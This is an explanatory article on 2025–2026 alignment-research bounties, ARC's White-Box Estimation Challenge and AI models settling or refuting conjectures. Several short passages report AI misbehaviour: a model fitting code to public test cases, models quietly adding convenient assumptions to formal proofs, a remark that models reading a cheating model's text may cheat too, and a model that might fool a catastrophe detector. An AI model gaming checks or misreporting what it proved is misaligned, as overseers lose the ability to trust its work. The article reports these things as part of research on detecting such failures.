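The second bounty concerns variables that meet the redundancy conditions but need not explain the dependence between the observations. Λ is redundant with error ε if *I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) and *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) are both at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a maximal redundant variable, Ω, always exists. Ω must itself be nearly redundant, *X*₁ and *X*₂ together must nearly determine it, and it must contain nearly everything that any other redundant variable reveals about them. As *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* explains, a proof with good enough bounds would also settle the first conjecture, so it could have earned both sums.

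In the exact case, Ω is again the block label. In the approximate case, building Ω by listing all the redundant variables together can let their small errors add up.

One commenter turned this into a counterexample. Suppose *X*₁ is a fair coin flip and *X*₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The flip is then a redundant variable with an error of 0.081 bits. Now let *X*₁ be a thousand such flips and *X*₂ the thousand copies. Each flip is still redundant with an error of 0.081 bits, so Ω has to contain nearly all of them. If Ω lists them all, its error is 81 bits, and adding more flips can make the error arbitrarily large.

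The commenter acknowledged a gap in the argument, because a better-chosen Ω might keep only what each flip shares with its copy. The block argument appears to close the gap. For one flip and its copy, all four combinations are possible, so a variable with no redundancy error would have to be constant and reveal nothing about the flip. Any Ω that reveals most of the flip must therefore have some minimum error. The flips are independent, so these minimum errors add up.

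Another reader later posted a different construction. *X*₁ is a string of *n* random bits, and *X*₂ is a copy of the string, except that with a small probability ε it is blank. Each bit is redundant with error ε. If Ω contains the string even when *X*₂ is blank, its error is *n*ε. If Ω is blank whenever *X*₂ is, someone who has seen only *X*₁ can't be sure whether Ω is blank. That uncertainty is about 8 times ε when ε is 0.01 and about 21 times ε when ε is one in a million, so no fixed multiple of ε is enough to bound the error.

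Both counterexamples apply to the conjecture with the kind of bounds the bounty asked for, but a weaker version might survive. The first commenter suggested judging a redundant variable by the fraction of its information that is shared, which would allow a larger error in a variable containing more shared information. But this commenter doubted that the problem had an easy solution, because it generalises a quantity called Gács–Körner common information, and information theorists have long struggled to define redundancy among several variables.

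When Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved the first conjecture, they reduced the total on offer to $500 and said they had claimed the other $500 themselves. They have not said whether either counterexample earns part of the remaining money. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) announced a machine-checked proof of the first conjecture. A reader then asked whether there had been any progress on the second, but the reply discussed only the first.

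## The 2026 contest to estimate a neural network's average output

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which asked outsiders to write programs that estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs. Each program receives the network's weights and can use only a limited amount of computation. This problem was much closer to ARC's own research than its 2023 matrix problems, which asked for proofs and concerned a simplified network with no nonlinear steps. ARC regarded its earlier prizes as more educational or less central to its research.

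A white-box method uses a network's weights, while a black-box method only runs the network and observes its output. Despite the contest's name, entrants could use either.

### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple plan in which a second AI system, the detector, labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label is then the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would look for the kinds of input that raise this probability and train the model to lower it. A clever enough model might fool the detector, a problem ARC hopes to deal with separately. The contest is about estimating the average.

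The obvious method, running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes, can miss rare ones. If one input in a million leads to a catastrophe, there is a 94 percent chance that 65,000 runs will include none. The estimate is then zero, which gives the developers nothing to train against.

Neyman and colleagues give an example of how knowing a model's structure would help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

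Real networks won't be so tidy, and ARC expects that an explanation of a network's structure could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to use it. By contrast, most other research on how networks work internally aims to give people a partial understanding.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) state it in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* as the claim that whenever a computation starts from a random input, some mechanistic estimator predicts its average output at least as well as random sampling does. A mechanistic estimator works out the answer from the structure of the computation instead of running it many times. The principle would be trivial if sampling itself were allowed as the estimator. The evidence for it is mainly that it seems to hold in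 some cases and that no one has found a convincing counterexample. A stronger version, in which the estimator is strictly better than sampling, turned out to be false in December 2026.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC would use such estimators. ARC would monitor a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use that record to keep an estimator accurate. The estimator would give the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if nobody had ever seen the model fail, and training would then lower that probability.

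ARC is a long way from this. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step is keeping up with each step of training, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult. The contest covers only the base case. A contest on trained networks would be more relevant but harder to design, because entrants could fit a predictor to many trained networks in advance without learning how any of them work.

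### From one unit to many layers

The contest uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results to get a number *z*, and outputs max(*z*, 0). This last step is called a ReLU. The contest draws the network's inputs independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first layer, *z* is therefore also normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation σ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The unit's average output is

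E[max(*z*, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ *z* · e^(−*z*²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) d*z* = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

Someone who samples instead has to contend with the variance of the output, which is σ²/2 − σ²/(2π), or about 0.341σ². The average of *N* runs has a typical error of

0.584σ/√*N*.

With 10,000 runs, the sampling error is about 1.5 percent of the correct answer. Reducing the error tenfold takes a million runs, whereas the formula gives the exact answer directly from the weights.

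The second layer is harder because its inputs are neither normal nor independent. A common approach is to treat *z* as normal anyway, with the correct mean and variance. Finding the variance requires knowing how the first layer's outputs vary together. For example, if one unit outputs max(*x*, 0) and another outputs max(−*x*, 0), their sum is |*x*|, which has a variance of 0.36. Treating the two as independent would give 0.68.

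The normal shape is only an approximation. Suppose two first-layer units output max(*x*₁, 0) and max(*x*₂, 0), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent, and a second-layer unit subtracts one from the other. Then *z* has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so the formula gives an average output of 0.329. The true average is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282, so the estimate is 17 percent too high. A sum of 256 outputs is much closer to normal than a difference of two, but a smaller error remains.

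ARC's method, cumulant propagation, reduces the error by tracking more than means and covariances. Cumulants are quantities that describe the shape of a distribution, and those from the third order onwards measure lopsidedness and other departures from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. For a layer of 256 units, the table of covariances has 65,536 entries, the third-order table nearly 17 million and the fourth-order table 4.3 billion, so ARC stores compressed versions.

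This works well in wide, shallow networks. Hilton reports that for a fixed depth and a given accuracy, ARC's best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units in a layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as *N* runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* with an error of under 30 percent, while *N* samples are useless for estimating probabilities that small.

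The estimates become less accurate with depth, because each layer's are calculated from the previous layer's. The weights are scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade as they pass through the network. An error in the estimated means also passes through almost unchanged, and every layer adds its own. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's AI-assisted survey of what other entrants published, includes several measurements of this. In one, the error of ARC's third-order method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of depth. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

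Correcting the errors one at a time can reduce accuracy. In another experiment from the survey, an entrant replaced one method's estimated variances with the true ones, and the final answer became 8.5 times worse because the inaccurate variances had been cancelling errors elsewhere. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), adding higher-order cumulants improves the estimate at first but eventually makes it diverge, though ARC thought this mattered mostly for networks much narrower than the ones in the contest.

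### Budgets, scores and prizes

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first phase with prizes opened on 18 June, after a warm-up round. Phase 2 closed on 17 October.

| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
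| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

The computing budget in every round was enough for about 65,000 plain runs of the network, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. The organisers used around 15,000 times as much computation, or nearly a billion runs, to produce the Phase 1 reference answers.

According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the grader multiplies the average squared error over the last layer's units by the share of the budget that the program used, and lower scores are better. In Phase 1, the multiplier could not fall below one tenth. Down to that limit, using less of the budget doesn't change the expected score for plain sampling, because halving the number of runs doubles the expected squared error and halves the multiplier. A cumulant method's error doesn't shrink with more computation, so the method benefits from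 using less.

The Phase 1 prizes were $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores, and $10,000 for the method that ARC thought most improved its understanding of the problem. All four prizes doubled in Phase 2. Awards of $500 to $5,000 were also available for useful contributions to the contest itself, such as feedback on the rules and software.

In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it was most interested in awarding the discretionary prize for mechanistic methods, and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, performance tricks and unreadable code written by language models. Clever sampling could still qualify if it relied on an interesting observation about the network's structure. ARC strongly encouraged entrants to explain their method in a technical report and to label any explanation they hadn't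 checked as guesswork.

ARC had a good reason to keep this discretion, because a score measures a program's accuracy but doesn't show whether its method could be extended to trained networks.

### Phase 1: better ways of sampling

Well over a hundred teams or individuals probably took part, though AIcrowd does not appear to have published the number. A comparison of the public leaderboard before and after its last rescoring covers 147 entries, and one participant scanned 1,405 graded submissions.

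In the warm-up round, where the networks had only 8 layers, the leading entries seem to have combined variants of ARC's own method with small trained networks. With 32 layers, the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. Plain sampling with the whole budget has an average squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. This is nearly the error expected from averaging 65,000 runs, since a unit's output has a variance of about 0.04 from run to run and averaging divides that variance by the number of runs. Much of what entrants published was about getting more information from each run.

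One idea was to space the inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random. The networks add no constants to their sums, so doubling every input doubles every output. An entrant can account for the input's length exactly and only has to average over its direction. In two dimensions, for example, the average of max(cos θ, 0) over all directions is 1/π, or 0.318. Eight evenly spaced directions give 0.302, an error of 0.017, while eight random directions have a typical error of 0.136.

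Spacing directions evenly in 256 dimensions takes more ingenuity. Two entrants, skye_nygaard and konstantin_baltsat, independently found the same set of 66,048 directions. The set contains 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites, and any two directions from different groups are within four degrees of perpendicular. The survey counted four independent versions by the end of the phase.

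Another entrant, kaileh57, then proved that in an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of that many directions with non-negative weights can improve on this design by more than about 0.02 percent. Yet the design's expected squared error is only about a third lower than that of random pairs of opposite directions. Large further gains would have to come from adapting the directions to the particular network, allowing negative weights, or reducing the computation each run needs.

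Team SOX reduced the computation each run needed by sorting the units. If a rough calculation puts a unit's *z* more than three standard deviations below zero, its output is almost always zero and the program can skip it. If *z* is that far above zero, the ReLU almost never changes it, so the unit's average follows directly from its inputs. The program uses its samples on the units in between. Several later entrants used the same scheme and credited the team.

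The table gives public Phase 1 results in units of 10⁻⁷, except for plain sampling, which is the reference figure.

| Method | Average squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with the whole budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Sampling with sorted units (Team SOX) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Evenly spaced directions (konstantin_baltsat) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Evenly spaced directions, corrected with cumulants (Team Puffi) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
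| Cumulants without sampling (Team Puffi) | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Unpublished method at the top of the public leaderboard | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Team Puffi's correction shows how a mechanistic method can be useful even when it performs worse than sampling. Cumulant propagation is still accurate after nine layers, so the team compared its estimate there with their sample's average. The difference indicates how unrepresentative the sample is. They worked out the likely effect on the final layer and subtracted most of it, which reduced the squared error by 17.6 percent.

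Their other entry is closer to what ARC asked for. It uses algebra from cosmology to replace the huge fourth-order table with a few patterns of joint variation. In the team's tests, its squared error after 32 layers was 77 percent below that of ARC's third-order method and 48 percent below that of the fourth-order method. It used about one two-hundredth of the fourth-order method's compute, but its error was still nearly eight times that of the evenly spaced directions. The entry contributed an apparently new mechanistic idea but scored much worse than plain sampling.

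The success of sampling is a setback for ARC's current algorithms, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists. It also provides little evidence about estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, because the contest asks for the average of a quantity that varies moderately from run to run, which sampling estimates well. A contest to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million output would have suited ARC's purpose better, though the organisers would have needed many more runs to produce reliable reference answers.

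### What the leaders kept to themselves

Most of the best methods were still secret when Phase 1 ended. One participant scanned the 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, hardly any of which had a public explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* attributes this to the incentives: "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". Entrants had good reason to keep their methods secret while competing for $25,000, with another $50,000 to follow in Phase 2.

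The unpublished method at the top of the leaderboard had about a fifth of the squared error of the best entries based on evenly spaced directions. The survey's author suspects that it weights the directions differently for each network. Another entrant, andrei_bulzan, had shown that this could work in principle by using the right answers to choose the weights, which removed about 96 percent of the error. The best rule bulzan could find without the answers removed about 1 percent.

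This secrecy is probably temporary for the winners, because they have to release their code under an open-source licence or give up the prize. Entrants who do well without winning don't have to release theirs.

Entrants who published built on one another's work. The entrant pranay212 combined Team SOX's way of sorting units with another set of evenly spaced directions, and got a lower squared error than either approach alone. Participants also shared lists of ideas that had failed, as well as data sets, including one with the correct averages for 500,000 networks.

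### AI models as entrants' assistants

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and said it held the contest partly to find out how far the models could get. Entrants used them heavily, and all fourteen write-ups that the survey added in its August update acknowledged their help. The entrant bulzan, whose report is 82 pages long, wrote, "I have not touched one line in Visual Studio Code throughout this competition." Another participant said they had been "kind of worthless" next to the AI tools that did most of the work.

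This makes it harder to interpret the agreement between entrants. Four teams choosing the same 66,048 directions is weaker evidence that the choice is natural if they all consulted similar models, because they may have got the idea from those models, a possibility that bulzan also raised.

The entrant keenanpepper, who listed the model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, found after about ninety experiments that their program's central component used 61 percent of the computation but had almost no effect on the estimates. Another entrant recorded that a different model auditing GPT-5.5's code found that it had fitted a program to the public test cases. ARC had said at the start that it wasn't sure it could draw general insights from strong entries written mainly by language models. These cases suggest that such entries can at least be checked by removing parts and seeing what happens.

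### Repairing the score

Entrants found problems with both the test cases and the measurement of computation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the user marius_binner pointed to a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden test network but varying amounts on the public ones. This was very unlikely to be chance, and suggested that the program treated the public networks specially.

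The organisers replied that they graded every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks to watch for such differences. They said they would decide the prizes by rerunning up to two submissions from each team on newly generated networks, not by the leaderboard, and would use enough networks to separate close competitors.

Fitting a program to the public cases therefore shouldn't win any money, but an implausible score can still waste other people's time. For part of Phase 1, two entries at the top of the leaderboard had squared errors of a few billionths, which plain sampling would need at least ten million runs to match. At least two participants tried to work out what method could be so accurate. The final rescoring removed both entries, apparently without a public explanation, and one of their submitters reappeared on the leaderboard with an ordinary score.

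The program that counts operations also had faults. One participant, mliston, reported that it counted only about half the operations in a certain kind of calculation. Because mliston's best score, eleventh on the public leaderboard, depended on this undercount, mliston declared the score invalid and did not put it forward for the final judging. Another entrant had checked the standard operations and found no such loopholes.

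During Phase 1, entrants could run code outside the counter, and the time it took counted against them. AIcrowd banned this for Phase 2, allowing only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. Automated checks examined each submission, and AI agents and then people could review anything suspicious. AIcrowd also cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10, which left less room for trial and error on the public networks.

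These changes forced honest entrants to rewrite any program that used other software libraries. Participants reported further counting errors during Phase 2. The organisers planned to correct the counter and rescore the affected entries before teams chose which entries to submit for the final rerun.

### A wider and shallower network

The organisers had changed the networks for Phase 2 to help cumulant methods, and measurements by the entrant jamesrahenry suggest that the change helped a great deal. The tests gave sampling the same amount of computation as a simple cumulant method. Sampling overtook the cumulant method before 24 layers in networks with 64 units per layer, but needed 48 layers or more to do so with 1,024 units. The two methods performed about equally at the network size used in Phase 1, and the Phase 2 networks are well inside the range where cumulants do better.

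Entrants returned to cumulants. *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes a third-order method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard while using a quarter of the budget. It also lists 25 ideas that didn't work.

Others combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that is three quarters propagation and one quarter sampling. To see why this can help, suppose the two errors are independent and sampling has three times the squared error of propagation. The blend's squared error is then

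(3/4)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 3 = 0.75

times that of propagation alone. The entry reports an improvement of 24.85 percent over its baseline, close to what this simple calculation predicts.

Changing the networks made sense because the organisers wanted mechanistic ideas, and another phase with 32 narrow layers might have produced little except further refinements of sampling. But the change would make a mechanistic victory in Phase 2 weaker evidence for the matching sampling principle, which is supposed to hold for every network, because the organisers had just moved away from the shape that mechanistic methods handled worst. Deep networks remain the harder test. ARC is working on them by tracking in detail only the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most, because deeper layers have fewer of these. It expects cumulant methods to beat carefully chosen samples in the long run, and planned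 to build a strong sampling program for comparison.

ARC may also overlook some of the work its discretionary prize is meant to reward. It planned to read the reports on roughly the ten highest-scoring submissions, possibly more, and reward the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved performance the most. In Phase 1, that could have excluded Team Puffi's cumulant entry, which greatly improved ARC's own approach but ranked far below the top ten. The problem should be smaller in Phase 2, where cumulant methods were competitive.

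A participant wrote on the contest forum that the winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026. By early December, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appeared to have published the final ranking for either phase or ARC's choice of the best algorithmic contributions. ARC had also not said which ideas, if any, were new to it. The organisers have promised a report that classifies the methods and have tentatively scheduled a workshop for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

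## AI systems settle two alignment conjectures, August to December 2026

On 11 August 2026, David Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture for which he and John Wentworth had offered $500 in April 2025. Their own earlier proof had failed. The new one took Lorell about a month of experiments with AI models, and he published it in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step. In December, ARC reported that an AI model had refuted one of its conjectures, which its researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year working on.

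### What Lorell proved

The conjecture was that whenever two observations have a stochastic natural latent, a variable that explains the dependence between them and can be recovered from either, they also have a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Lorell's theorem makes this precise. There is a number *C* such that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some function Γ of the observations satisfies

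*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Γ) + *H*(Γ | *X*₁) + *H*(Γ | *X*₂) ≤ *C* × [*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + *I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) + *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂)]

for every latent Λ. The left side adds up Γ's errors as a deterministic latent, and the right side adds up Λ's errors as a stochastic one. The same *C* works for every distribution, however many values the observations can take.

If each of Λ's three errors is at most ε, each of Γ's is at most 3*C*ε. The theorem therefore answers the bounty question. However, Lorell's first proof gave *C* = 1771, so its bound was far above the 2ε or 3ε that he and Wentworth had asked for.

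A bound with such a large constant can be weak. For two coin flips, a latent that never changes has only one error, the information the flips share, which is at most 1 bit. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless Λ's errors total less than 1/1771 of a bit. The last column of the table gives this threshold for each value *C* has had.

| *C* | Where it comes from | Λ's errors must total less than |
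|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Lorell's first Lean proof | 0.0006 bits |
| 698 | A reader working with Anthropic's Claude Fable | 0.0014 bits |
| 96 | A later contribution to Lorell's files | 0.010 bits |
| 1.948 | Lower bound: no proof can do better | 0.51 bits |

The theorem is more useful for larger observations. If two long strings share 1,000 bits, even the first version gives new information once Λ's errors total less than 0.56 bits.

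The lowest constant posted so far is 96, and the person who posted it was optimistic about reaching single digits. Lorell had expected the true value to be about 1.838, which appeared repeatedly in his tests and was close to the number Harwood and Gillen had found in the simplest case. After a reader questioned the figure, someone raised the lower bound to 1.948.

A smaller constant would also be worth having because its proof might explain more. One participant argued that if the true value is 2, a proof of 500 probably works by mechanisms that have little to do with why the conjecture is true. Another reader asked Lorell whether the problem had been so hard because a theory that would shorten the proof was missing, or because the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, and had not gone over the proof's internals carefully. He thought the proof was too ugly to write out in prose.

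The proof also doesn't show how to find Γ. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell had planned to search datasets for sets of three variables in which each explains the dependence between the other two, and then compute the deterministic relationship among them. If two observations each have ten possible values, there are 100 combinations and about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways to group them, too many to find the best function by trying them all. Lorell said he would like a constructive proof.

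### Whether the computer proved the right statement

One reader had already tried what Lorell did, prompting Claude Fable in the background for about two weeks. The model reported a similar result with a large constant, but it had also found and repaired flaws in its argument dozens of times. The reader told it to write the proof in Lean. For a week it replied that it needed only a couple more sessions, and the reader gave up without knowing how much of the argument was valid.

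Lean removes this doubt about the steps of a proof, but not about the theorem statement. A commenter on Lorell's announcement thought the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended, having seen this happen even with simple proofs. Someone else had a team of AI models look for such problems. The models found none, and this person joked that they might all be conspiring. Another reader replied that the models wouldn't need to conspire, because a model that reads a cheating model's text may start cheating too.

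A reader who had written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, without using AI, provided much better evidence. The reader added a little code connecting Lorell's files to the hand-written version, which proved that version too, and ran the proof through comparator, a checker that is harder to cheat than Lean's standard one. A mistake in Lorell's statement would therefore hardly matter now. Anyone who doubts the result can read the hand-written statement and its definitions, and otherwise has to trust only the checking software. Two people might still have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but that is much less likely than an AI model quietly adding a convenient assumption, which this reader had seen models do.

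An extension of the theorem soon showed that the worry was reasonable. A participant, helped mainly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. The participant had read the formal definitions and approved of them, but then noticed an embarrassing mistake. The proof covered latents that are recoverable from all the observations but one, whereas the intended latents are recoverable from any single observation. With three observations, the first kind is like a password that any two of three people can reconstruct together, and the second is like a password that each of them knows. The participant later added proofs for the second kind and for every case in between.

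The version with the constant 698 had a smaller mismatch. Claude Opus 5 reran the proof and confirmed that it had no skipped steps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. But it noticed that the main theorem, which other people would import into their own work, still had the constant 1771.

### A stricter version fails

The participant who had reduced the constant to 698 disliked adding the errors together, because Γ could then explain the dependence between the observations a little less well than Λ and offset this with smaller errors elsewhere. The participant wanted Γ to explain the dependence at least as well as Λ, with redundancy errors no more than a fixed multiple of Λ's.

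Another reader, who described the subject as over their head, posted a disproof by Claude Opus 5. Let *X*₁ be a fair coin flip and *X*₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Let Λ be blank 99 percent of the time and equal *X*₁ otherwise.

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Λ, blank 99 percent of the time | 0.526 | 0.005 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 |
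| The first flip | 0 | 0.469 |

The constant explains slightly less of the dependence than Λ does, so it does not qualify under the stricter conjecture. Every other function of the two flips has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times Λ's. The ratio rises to a million if Λ is blank all but one time in a million, so no fixed multiple of Λ's errors is large enough.

This example doesn't contradict the proved theorem, since the first flip has a smaller total error than Λ. Opus 5 also explained that the failure arises because a stochastic latent can switch between two deterministic ones by tossing a coin, which a single function can't do. Even a small fixed allowance for worse mediation would remove the problem. The participant accepted the disproof and then looked for a weaker version that might be true.

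### Nobody collected the bounty

Lorell and Wentworth had closed the bounty in August 2025, when they thought their own proof was correct, and there is no sign that they paid anyone for the 2026 work. Lorell could hardly have claimed the bounty, since he was one of the people offering it. If an outsider had submitted the same proof while the bounty was open, he and Wentworth would have had to decide whether 1771 was close enough to 2 or 3.

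The readers who improved the constant did so without pay. One ran AI models on the conjecture just to use up a weekly allowance. Another used a great many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) because the problem was fun, but doubted that it mattered as much to the larger research programme as Wentworth and Lorell had expected.

### Beating sampling by just enough

ARC conjectured a stronger form of its matching sampling principle. The principle is that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as random sampling. In the stronger form, the estimator always beats sampling by enough to make a certain sum finite.

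The sum adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows from one run to two, three and so on. As Neyman and colleagues set out, averaging *t* random runs gives an expected squared error of σ²/*t*, where σ² is the variance of the output. The total for sampling after *T* runs is therefore

σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*) ≈ σ² × (ln *T* + 0.577).

This total grows very slowly but without limit. An error that shrinks only slightly faster, for example as σ²/(*t*(1 + ln *t*)²), can have a finite total. The table gives both totals in units of σ².

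| Runs | Total for sampling | Total for the faster estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.63 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21.3 | 1.65 |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of runs adds another 6.9 to the first total, but the second never reaches 1.70.

An example from Neyman and colleagues shows how using a computation's structure can make the sum finite. A program takes 100 bits of input and outputs 0 or 1, but only the first ten bits matter, and its outputs on the 1,024 possible settings of those bits look random. An estimator that uses this structure can check the settings one at a time and count each unchecked one as one half. After *t* checks, its expected squared error is (1,024 − *t*)/(4 × 1,024²), which reaches zero after it checks every setting. These errors add up to 0.125. The total for sampling is about 1.9 after the same number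 of runs, and it keeps growing.

The estimator in this example is mechanistic because it doesn't assume that the settings it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Winer says ARC usually defines the term this way. An estimator can choose at random what to examine and still be mechanistic, provided that it draws no conclusion about the rest. ARC's researchers can apply the rule to a particular algorithm, but they have no formal definition that a computer could apply.

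ARC hoped that researchers could look for any estimator with a finite sum instead of looking for mechanistic estimators directly. This might lead them to mechanistic estimators if some mechanistic estimator always achieved a finite sum, and AI systems are much better at working towards a formal target like that. Hilton and colleagues found several estimators with a finite sum. One estimates how often random settings satisfy a random logical formula. Another estimates the covariances of the outputs of several linear steps in sequence, a setup much like the networks behind ARC's 2023 matrix problems.

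### The counterexample

ARC had worked on the conjecture for around six months and was about to release a paper on it when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. ARC and OpenAI were collaborating directly, and there was no prize for solving the problem. ARC then published the paper in roughly its original form, with a note on 4 December that the conjecture had failed.

The counterexample uses a long chain of random maps, each sending every state to another state. An input specifies a starting state and one of a huge number of groups of maps. The output is 1 or −1, depending on where the path through that group's maps ends. Paths through random maps tend to merge, so a program can store some paths in advance and jump to the end of a stored path as soon as it reaches one. For a chain of about a million maps, this takes on the order of 65,000 rounds of lookups. The rest of the construction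 encodes the maps in the input bits so that the lookups take little computation.

ARC has not written a proper explanation of why this defeats every possible estimator. It published a one-paragraph summary by GPT-6 Astra, and the same model can readily reconstruct a counterexample from it. Hilton and colleagues checked the counterexample in Lean and studied it until they were confident that it exposes a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

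The counterexample strictly refutes only a version of the conjecture that counts how many times an estimator looks up a value, not how long it computes. Extending the result to computing time may require an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. ARC considers the main conjecture very likely false. However, the counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and ARC's confidence in that principle has fallen only slightly.

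Some methods that space their test inputs evenly, as several leading entrants in the 2026 contest did, often achieve a finite sum without being mechanistic. So even if the conjecture had been true, the plan could have failed, because someone searching for a finite sum could have found one of these methods instead of a mechanistic one. ARC still sometimes gives AI systems the sum as a target, but it no longer prioritizes the research.

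### Was it a mistake to work on the problem?

Hilton and colleagues call the person-year "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", meaning that ARC should have known better at the time, mainly because AI systems would predictably soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. Hilton himself had forecast this about a year earlier in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, arguing that AI would improve especially fast in mathematics because computers can check the answers. He thought that within four to eight years a model might be able to settle in a couple of hours any question that a human mathematician could settle in ten years. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

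The criticism seems fair for the months spent trying to prove the conjecture, but less clearly so for the rest of the person-year. The model refuted a carefully reformulated version, and somebody had to produce that version and see why it mattered. The estimators ARC found along the way also remain valid. Winer had written in June that ARC still learned new and important lessons every time it built an estimator for a new kind of computation. If that is right, ARC gained something from doing the work that it would have missed by waiting for a model's answer.

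Since the counterexample, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. A forum user called wingspan had recommended a similar change for alignment research generally, with less effort spent proving hard results and more spent turning philosophical ideas into mathematics. A reader of Hilton's forecast had doubted that proofs were the main bottleneck even in mathematics, because some mathematicians say the hard part is deciding what to prove.

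This division of labour depends on AI remaining worse at concepts than at proofs. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks this is possible. In *Returning to ARC*, he warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. He therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as they can before a crisis makes human attention scarce. ARC is also hiring someone to automate its technical work as quickly as possible.

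Some evidence indicates that AI needs less human guidance than this suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and tested them by training a model for about half an hour at a time. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

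But all ten behaviours already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether an idea worked. Chen and colleagues distinguish these tasks from ones that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's 2022 contest. Their results provide little evidence about whether an AI could work out what a good solution to that problem would look like.

### What a bounty can still buy

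Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 in 2025 to buy time and talent they lacked. In 2026 a reader who didn't follow the mathematics could get a correct disproof from Claude and post it. Anyone planning a bounty should first put the question to a public model, which will probably cost much less than the bounty. If the model can find a loophole in the conjecture, the first successful claim is likely to use it. This check would have helped with ARC's 2023 matrix question, where readers had to point out that the diagonal must be known.

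Money might still attract people with better models or more skill at using them. ARC's counterexample came from a model the public couldn't use, and Lorell succeeded on a problem after another person's weeks of prompting had failed. But neither advantage is likely to last long for any particular problem, because public models keep improving. A sponsor who isn't in a hurry could try again in six months.

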